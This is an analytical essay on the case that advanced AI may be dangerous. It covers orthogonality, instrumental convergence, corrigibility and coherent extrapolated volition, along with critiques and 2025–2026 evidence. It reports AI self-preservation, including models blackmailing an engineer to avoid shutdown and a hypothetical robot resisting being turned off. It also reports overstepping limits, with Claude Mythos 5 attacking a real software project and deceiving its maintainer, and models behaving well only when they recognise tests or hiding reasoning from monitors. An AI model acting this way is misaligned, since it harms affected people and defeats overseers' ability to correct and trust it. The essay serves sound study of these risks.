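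The first premise is the easiest to accept in late 2026. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the danger, gives a reason to doubt that AI will stop near the level of the best human scientists. Companies can make an AI larger by adding hardware, whereas the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. The essay also predicts that AI will be superhuman at some things while still subhuman at others. That fits the past year, in which AI solved dozens of open problems in mathematics but didn't replace the researchers at AI companies.

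### Clever agents with strange goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An AI could have a great deal of this skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer to pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same planning without the aliens' offer.

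Bostrom argues that a really intelligent being could still devote itself to counting sand, though many people feel it would see that this is pointless. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. When he plans ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI might plan superbly without being able to fully understand them.

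Bostrom's reply depends on defining intelligence narrowly. That is fair, because the danger would come from the AI's skill at planning. But the thesis removes only one reason for confidence, the hope that an intelligent AI would also be kind. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be possible without being easy to build. He does suspect that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would be easier to make than one that shares people's goals.

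### What a chess robot would do

The third premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes tendencies that advanced AI of any design would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. It will also try to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources. If its designers forbid it to alter its own code, it will treat the rule as an obstacle and perhaps build a second machine to do the forbidden calculations.

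Bostrom generalised this as instrumental convergence. He argued that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to survive, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. He thought "drive" was a misleading word for these reasons, because nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reason to do it.

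Even a modest goal can have this effect. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can't be certain that it counted them correctly, so it keeps checking. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and each check halves it. Every further check helps a little, so if checking uses nothing the AI cares about, it will never stop, and it will always have a use for more resources. But if it treats each check as a loss equal to a millionth of the paperclips' value, it will stop after the thirteenth. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that cares about only one thing than for one that also minds using electricity or annoying its owners.

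Bostrom adds other qualifications. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent with powerful rivals may find no resources left to seize, or find seizing them too risky. His conclusions are firmest for an AI that has no serious rivals and can easily turn matter into whatever it wants.

### Small omissions and permanent mistakes

The fourth premise is that caring about people is hard to specify. This matters because an AI that cared about people might leave them enough resources. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines writing human values as a sum of 245 parts, from U1 to U245. Designers who gave an AI ten commandments might capture rough versions of the first ten parts. The AI would then disregard the other 235, for instance by protecting people from harm at the cost of their liberty.

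Whether omitting one value ruins the outcome depends on how the values combine. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between safety and liberty, but its designers mentioned only safety, so it spends all 100 on that. If the value of the result is the sum of the two amounts, the omission makes no difference, because every split totals 100. If it is their product, the AI's choice is worth zero, while an even split would have been worth 2,500. Yudkowsky's formula is a sum, so it doesn't by itself support the strongest version of the premise. But he offered it only as a simplification, and many human values do seem to depend on one another. Even perfect safety, for example, seems to be worth much less in a life without freedom. An AI that ignores a value can also do worse than produce none of it, for example by causing pain because it is indifferent to it.

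The fifth premise is that the AI may stop its designers from correcting its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. Otherwise, the designers could fix each omission as they noticed it and wouldn't need to get the list right at the start. Suppose an AI wants as many smiling faces as possible and has begun to manufacture tiny ones. It expects to make a trillion if nobody interferes and none if engineers correct its goal. By its current goal, even a 1 per cent chance of stopping the engineers is worth an expected ten billion faces.

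If an AI has no chance of stopping people from interfering with it, it does better to cooperate. Bostrom warns that an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi could behave well for as long as this got it more digits, and destroy people as soon as it expected that to get it more. Good behaviour while an AI is weak is therefore poor evidence about what it would do with more power.

Yudkowsky tried to solve this problem from the beginning. In 2001 he divided the work into three parts: getting the AI to make the right decisions, enabling it to learn what they are, and making it want to learn. He thought only the last was unique to friendly AI. If an AI regarded its goals as an imperfect attempt at what its programmers should have written, it would welcome corrections, and most of the programmers' mistakes would pose little risk.

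### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2004 essay proposed what such an AI should try to learn. It begins with an example in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Fred wants the diamond, so in one sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition".

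Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would also predict how they would influence one another as they changed. Then it would act where their wishes most clearly agreed.

Extrapolation can overrule what a person wants now. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but he really hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less he would be horrified by his plan. CEV would leave the killing out of Fred's extrapolated volition.

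Under CEV, a strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That might justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. If people's wishes proved too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

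Tarleton (2010) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that this plan is attractive because it avoids programming any particular moral theory into the AI. Yudkowsky complained that everyone else who proposed principles for AI had forgotten to ask what would happen if the principles were wrong. CEV provides for this, because people's extrapolated wishes could include replacing CEV with something else.

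Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, but he was rejecting only part of CEV. He had confused its use as a permanent way to run the world with its use as a first step that would ask people what should come next. He kept CEV as a first step but dropped the detailed voting rules, because they might make that step too hard to replace. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* repeats his remark as a verdict on CEV itself.

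The proposal has serious difficulties even as a first step. People's values may not converge, however much they learn. The programmers also have to choose the initial definition of volition, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final results, each acceptable by its own standards.

When Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004, he already thought it harder to design any target that wouldn't accidentally wipe out humanity than to choose a good one. He later gave up on CEV as a goal for the first powerful AI because it was far too complicated to teach correctly at the first attempt, when a failure might be fatal. He came to think that if people had to build such an AI, it should do some limited task and leave them able to correct it. CEV could wait until they knew how to give an AI a complicated goal reliably.

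### From written goals to trained ones

The early programme assumed that designers would understand the AI's goals because they had written them, or the procedure for learning them. They would then show that the goals stayed the same while the AI rewrote itself. Yudkowsky considered this problem "relatively straightforward" in theory, and much of the institute's later mathematics, including its decision theory, came from trying to solve versions of it.

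The 2004 essay also lists easier ways to build an AI that would wipe out humanity. One is to try things until some work, without necessarily understanding why, and another is to rely on growing computing power. Companies came to build AI in much this way. They train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody writes its goals anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares rebuilt the argument around this method in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They first argue that training an AI to do sufficiently impressive things tends to make it want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers events towards it, anticipates obstacles and changes its plans when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings. An AI has to do this to succeed at long and difficult tasks, so training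 it to succeed at them also trains this behaviour.

The second step is that training doesn't control what the AI ends up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought food that helped them survive and reproduce. This left people with a taste for sweetness, which matched what selection rewarded only while sweet things were nourishing. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful could likewise acquire a preference for something that accompanied helpfulness during training but no longer does later.

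In the older smiling-faces example, the AI pursues exactly what its trainers measured, but they measured the wrong thing. On the new account, even a perfect measure wouldn't be enough, because the AI might learn to want something else that scored just as well. This makes complexity of value less important, because listing all of people's values correctly won't solve the problem if trainers can't reliably make an AI want even something simple.

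The last step in the argument is that even a small difference between an AI's goals and ours is enough to put people at risk. *Resources for Chapter 5* claims that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. For example, an AI whose goal was to receive the kind of messages satisfied users send could get more of them from programs that imitated those users. It would then not need the users, and instrumental convergence would give it reasons to seek their resources.

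*The Problem* sometimes argues more quickly, from the claim that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That claim may be true, but it isn't enough to show that a trained system would have bad goals, because training doesn't pick goals at random, just as breeding dogs doesn't produce a random animal. The book's second step has to explain why training misses the few acceptable goals, and the 2025 argument depends most on that step.

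The writer Scott Alexander pressed Yudkowsky on this in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. Most children whose parents punish them for stealing come to feel that stealing is wrong. Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't do the same, and whether evolution had prepared children to take punishment as a moral lesson. An AI without that preparation might learn only to avoid stealing while someone could punish it. Yudkowsky answered that everything Alexander had named would go wrong at once. How far today's models support his answer is an empirical question.

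### With and without an explosion

None of the first four premises requires an intelligence explosion. AI could surpass people even if it took decades. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and human values would be just as complex if progress were slow. Instrumental convergence also holds at any speed, although slower progress makes an AI more likely to have rivals, which Bostrom thought was one of the conditions that might weaken the tendency. Speed isn't part of the book's account of training either.

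The fifth premise depends much more on speed. In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that an AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours and then have nearly absolute physical power, so its designers would have to get its goals right the first time. He thought such a rapid rise was the most likely outcome, but he also defended it as a cautious assumption, just as an engineer designing a toll bridge should assume ten times the expected number of cars, even though someone forecasting its income should assume half. This is a good reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

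Gradual progress would give an AI's makers more chances to correct its goals, but they might still miss a serious mistake. A company could rely on an AI for years before the AI became powerful enough to resist a change to its goals. If the AI had cooperated until then only because it was too weak to resist, earlier tests might not have revealed the problem.

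## Objections to the friendly AI thesis and the evidence so far

Critics of the friendly AI thesis have long complained that its supporters show only that an AI could end up with dangerous goals, and then treat this as likely. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been on good terms with the Singularity Institute for years, pressed the point in 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI might endanger humanity. But people at the institute seemed to believe that anyone who succeeded in building it would very probably wipe out the human race, and he couldn't find a clear argument for this in anything they had written. So he reconstructed one himself:

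- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- AI is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly at some point, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- An AI that did this would probably have no respect for people's right to exist, unless its designers had proved that it was friendly.

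Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed a great deal over time. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, because the proof would depend on current physics, which might be wrong. He wanted researchers to build early, limited versions of general AI and learn from experimenting with them.

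His request for a written argument was reasonable, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others have since provided one. AI companies have also done roughly what he proposed. They experiment on each generation of models before building the next, and they don't try to prove a model is friendly before releasing it.

Goertzel's 2015 essay *Superintelligence*, published after Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, conceded that the arguments had some logical foundation but objected that people were treating worst-case arguments as though they showed what was likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same criticism of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom defended the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, but it often appears in arguments that need a claim about which minds people will probably build. This criticism is correct, and it is why the more recent version of the case relies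 so heavily on how training works.

### AI that only gives advice

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, didn't recommend the institute to donors. He thought that a powerful AI would probably cause a disaster even if a team of experts gave it a goal they believed to be friendly. As an alternative, he suggested AI that works as a tool rather than an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would also drive there. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could work like Google Maps, and that people could use it to study the dangers of agents before building any.

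Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and said that the institute had not clearly answered some of Karnofsky's objections in writing, including the one about tools. Yudkowsky published an answer that June. He argued that a driver can easily judge a route because she mostly cares about how long it takes, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps and millions of consequences, and the tool would have to select which ones to show the user. To select well, it would need an accurate model of what people care about, and building that model is much of the problem that Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

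Some of Karnofsky's readers had a more practical objection. In stock trading, a program that advises a human trader loses to one that trades by itself within milliseconds. AI companies have faced a similar incentive. Their first popular chatbots mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had hoped, but customers had more use for systems that could do the work themselves. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that these agents would act against their developers' wishes. Karnofsky was one of the four main contributors to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which described the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through "misaligned autonomous actions" as very low but not negligible.

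Karnofsky was right that a highly capable AI needn't be an agent, and instrumental convergence doesn't obviously apply to a system that only displays an answer. But his objection is little reassurance if companies turn their tools into agents as soon as they can.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the argument that AI is dangerous uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. The claim that AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

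Müller and Cannon say the argument still fails if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, they say, the orthogonality thesis is false, because an AI that could examine its goals wouldn't keep just any goal. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the AI would escape control, because it couldn't think outside the task it had been given. They accept that such an AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

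In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon invited LessWrong's readers to look for mistakes in the argument. One weak point is the step from being able to examine a goal to being likely to give it up. An AI that asked whether paperclips were worth making would need some standard for answering, and if it cared only about paperclips, the answer would be yes. Similarly, a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays could think about that preference for years and still have it.

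The argument also doesn't need general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense. To escape control, an AI has to predict what people will do to stop it and find a way around them, and both are instrumental skills. Müller and Cannon are right that supporters have to show these skills are enough, but that is a question about what AI systems can do rather than what "intelligence" means.

### What a random goal would favour

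Gallow and Thorstad examine instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires and finds three biases in the kinds of act it would tend to prefer.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that its goal gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, so it is seldom very good or very bad. It is the best choice about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent each for A and B.

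Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and another towards acts that leave more choices open later. If one door leads to a single outcome and a second door leads to a choice among three, the best of the four outcomes is behind the second door three times out of four.

Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and gaining resources. A goal chosen at random from all possible goals is as likely to favour a world in which the AI is switched off as one in which it is running. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all. Even the bias towards keeping options open doesn't clearly make an AI dangerous to people, since an AI that wiped them out would lose every option that involved them.

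This is a good reply to anyone who argues from random goals. It is weaker against the argument from training, because companies train AI to finish tasks, and an AI that has been switched off can't finish any. Training could therefore produce a stronger preference for staying on than a random choice of goals would, but it could also produce a preference for obeying an instruction to shut down. Gallow's calculations leave training out, so we can't use them to tell which it would produce.

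Other researchers had tried to prove that AI would seek power. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues showed that in certain simple decision problems, most reward functions (rules that score an agent's results) make it best to keep options open. For example, most reward functions in the game Pac-Man favour avoiding the ghosts, because dying rules out everything else. Turner had already softened an earlier version of his claims in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after noticing that one of the relationships he had proved was partly true by definition. A critic later pointed out that the theorems generally don't cover problems with chance events or actions the agent can undo, though most real situations involve both.

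*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. Even without those challenges, a large gap would remain between the theorems and the fear that motivates them. An agent that avoids dying in Pac-Man is seeking power in Turner's sense, but people fear an AI that takes so much power that they lose control of their future. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries. Most countries want more power, but few try to destroy all their rivals, partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

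*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more moderate. It concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true, but may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, control of the banks is more useful for some goals, and control of the army for others. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute power. If one option would let the agent bring about any outcome it liked, that option would serve it at least as well as any other, whatever its goal. Bostrom had made a similar qualification.

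*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) objects to the claim that a rational AI will protect its goals. It argues that an agent which abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it can do everything the goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. This may be right about an agent with a goal such as "do my best at chess while I care about chess". But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, now or later, can foresee that it will make fewer of them if engineers change its goal, so letting them change it is a poor means to a goal it has now.

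The defensible version of instrumental convergence is therefore conditional. An AI has strong reasons to overpower everyone if it has a long-term goal, gives little weight to anything else and could plausibly succeed. None of the theorems shows that training will produce such an AI.

### Whether training instils values

The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they point out that trainers can adjust every connection in a neural network to improve its behaviour. Parents can't do this to a child's brain, yet most children grow up caring about other people. Researchers can also copy an AI, test it in thousands of invented situations and reset it afterwards. Belrose and Pope also argue that a model trained on human writing learns what people value before it can do anything very dangerous.

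One objection is to the premise that training doesn't control what an AI ends up wanting. Pope rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of training to natural selection because natural selection shaped only people's genes, which set up the brain's rewards and way of learning, and didn't control what each brain then learned during a lifetime. Trainers adjust the network itself, so he thinks training is more like a person's upbringing.

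In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that training will probably produce bad goals because bad goals far outnumber good ones. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs, then has to sort 20 new ones. There are 2^20 ways to label the new photographs, a little over a million, and all of them are compatible with perfect performance in training, but only one is completely correct. If every labeling were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Real networks do far better, so counting the possibilities is a bad way to predict what training produces.

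Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that this was the wrong thing to count. Training favours simple solutions, and a count that gives them more weight correctly predicts that networks will handle new photographs well. It is still unknown whether the simplest way for an AI to score well is to share its trainers' aims. The researcher Steven Byrnes thought that Belrose and Pope relied too much on systems that learn by imitating human writing. Future AI might learn mainly by trial and error, which would make it less likely to resemble us.

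The most serious difficulty is that trainers can adjust a network only towards behaviour they can recognise as good. An AI that is honest and one that is honest only when someone might check could get identical scores, in which case training would not favour the honest one. So Belrose and Pope's argument is strong where trainers can judge the results and much weaker where they can't. How far good behaviour carries over from training to new situations also matters, and researchers can test this.

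### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their written reasoning often included the argument that they couldn't serve their goal after being decommissioned. Omohundro had predicted this reasoning in 2007.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the behaviour arose because Anthropic's training had failed to cover it, not because the training had rewarded it. Claude 4 had learned how to behave mostly from ordinary conversations, whereas the scenarios let it act by using software. In this unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had absorbed from human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario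 had a name other than Claude.

They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
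| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The last result is the most striking, because in those examples the AI only gives advice and never faces a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19 per cent. Training on that statement and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. These improvements lasted through later training by trial and error.

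These findings give some support to both sides. Belrose and Pope would expect a small amount of good training to have a wide effect, and in some cases it did. But the second row of the table fits Yudkowsky's view better. Thousands of examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation barely changed what the model did. Training closely matched to the test also produced models that passed it without improving much on separate audits. Rewarding exactly the right acts can therefore still teach a model the wrong lesson.

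Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and don't know how well their methods will work on more capable ones. They don't expect the methods to stop an AI from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide a little evidence on whether training methods carry over to larger models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, and Yudkowsky worries most about faults that nobody knows how to measure.

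By December, people at Anthropic were less encouraging about how far alignment training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some didn't, but it suggests that the successes in the table aren't typical. Together, the two documents make it hard to believe that AIs acquire good values easily or by default, though neither shows that such values can't be trained into them.

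### When a model knows it is being tested

A low rate of misbehaviour means little if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Kutasov and colleagues give another reason to distrust that score. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and the model misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

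If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than 1 per cent of similar tests. But a model that is good only in tests would also pass all 300, so the result gives us no reason to believe that the model is always good rather than good only in tests. Another 3,000 tests that the model could recognise would not change this.

The underlying problem, according to Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), is that researchers can safely study an AI only in situations where it couldn't succeed in going rogue, but they need to know how it would behave in situations where it could. They must therefore make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour in the safe situations, and then understand how its behaviour carries over to the dangerous ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic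 document, is optimistic about present models. Its author would find it a close choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a typical human, but still regards the problem as unsolved for future systems.

### An attack on real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm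 resulted.

For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

This is some of the best evidence so far for the friendly AI thesis. The model deceived the maintainer as a means to an end, without being asked to and despite knowing that it was wrong. This is also a problem for Müller and Cannon, since an AI's ability to judge an act evidently doesn't guarantee that the judgment will affect what it does.

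But the testers had chosen the goal of breaking into something and had removed the safeguards, so the incident doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted power or would resist correction. Nor is nine in 43 an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real.

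In four other incidents, which are easier to excuse, Claude models broke into real systems during tests after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, which found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about how Anthropic's models have behaved so far, but most of the records come from situations in which the model had no opportunity to do anything comparable.

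### Low risk, mainly for want of ability

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own account, including some material left out of the public version. That material made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

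Present models' lack of ability is a good reason to think they are safe, but it isn't evidence of what a more capable model would do, and it may not last long. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model probably couldn't reliably carry out a research project lasting several weeks by itself. But METR's tests, which included 38 of its hardest software tasks, were too easy to find the limit of what the model could do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from July's models had been low, but added that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

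Monitoring may also be getting harder. Companies look for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is working on ways to detect misalignment from the network's internal activity instead. If such methods could reliably detect whether a model believed it was being tested, researchers could compare how it behaved when it did and when it didn't. This would show whether training had changed what the model does unobserved, but only for models that still couldn't overpower the people running the experiment.

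## Whether safe AI depends on solving decision theory

One can describe nearly all the evidence about present AI systems without mentioning Newcomb's problem, but MIRI spent about a decade on puzzles of that kind because it thought they would help make AI safe. MIRI says its focus from 2013 was agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners and decision-makers.

### MIRI's reasons

Soares and Fallenstein set out the rationale in 2014, arguing that testing can't show what a system will do in situations its designers never imagined. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which an algorithm had to evolve an oscillating circuit. It would have done so in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned tracks on its circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

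To trust a far more capable system, designers would need to know why its decision method should work in unfamiliar conditions. Soares and Fallenstein thought this required a formal definition of the best available decision. Nobody could run the definition as a program, but without it designers wouldn't know what their practical shortcuts were meant to approximate.

Leaving this problem to the AI may not fully solve it. An intelligent machine has reason to improve its own decision-making, but it will judge improvements by its present standard, and a CDT agent has reason to prepare only for predictors that haven't yet examined it.

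Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" shows how this could be expensive. A researcher who has a rich AI's original source code can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If it commits to refusing, an accurate researcher will foresee this from the old code and won't release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that its edit can't affect what the researcher reads in the old code. If it is sure that the researcher will predict payment from that code, it expects the virus anyway. Committing to refuse would then only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

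This is a good argument against expecting a CDT machine to repair itself completely, but a weaker one for the claim that safety depends on decision theory, because a better theory of choice helps an agent pursue any goal, including a bad one. An AI that wanted only paperclips would also benefit from being immune to blackmail. MIRI also needed the premise that an AI with good goals might do something disastrous because it reasoned badly about its choices.

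### Systems that nobody derived from a theory

Researchers in the programme also assumed that designers would choose an AI's decision procedure. AI companies instead train neural networks, and nobody writes CDT or UDT into them. The serious failures described so far, such as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, don't seem to have come from a mistaken decision theory.

MIRI could reply that it wanted a standard for judging any AI, however it was built. A trained system might also become able to redesign itself, and then its way of choosing would affect what it became. Demski's theorems on when agents would leave their own code unchanged address part of that problem. But a standard is useful only if people can agree on it and apply it. UDT still lacks an account of logical counterfactuals, and in some cases it conflicts with learning what people value. Developers can meanwhile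 test whether a model lies or resists correction without settling how it should choose in Newcomb's problem. Understanding decision theory well enough to recognise dangerous reasoning would help them, but that requires much less than solving it.

Some people hope that superintelligent systems will become updateless by themselves and so avoid destructive conflicts. Soto doubts that they would converge on one degree of updatelessness. An agent uses its prior to choose how much its decisions should depend on what it learns, and different systems may start with different priors. Retro blackmail is another reason for doubt, because a CDT agent that rewrites itself still gives in to threats based on its old code. Convergence would not necessarily prevent conflict either, because updateless agents with incompatible commitments can still end up in a war.

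Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if decision theory proved too hard to finish in time. The AI could try to work out which theory people would have wanted it to use, given more time to think. They pointed out that people would first have to trust the AI to answer that question.

AI is now good enough at philosophical argument to make this option worth considering. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measure how well models reason about questions that experiments and proofs can't readily settle. The best model they tested in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The year's mathematical discoveries don't show that AI is about to resolve the central disputes in decision theory, because those disputes have no equivalent of the proof checkers that give an AI reliable feedback when it trains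 on mathematics.

### What became of the programme

MIRI gave up most of this work because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, as it wrote in its strategy update (MIRI, 2024). It had become somewhat more hopeful about governments, and since 2023 had been seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI described public communication and policy change as its new top priority.

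In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it and its agent foundations researchers were parting ways. Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team.

One reader of the June newsletter objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. The objection has some force because MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand these systems far better, which requires someone to do the research. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee said, as a personal view, that the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agents. That may be true, but influencing how people discuss agents is different from having a method for making an AI safe.

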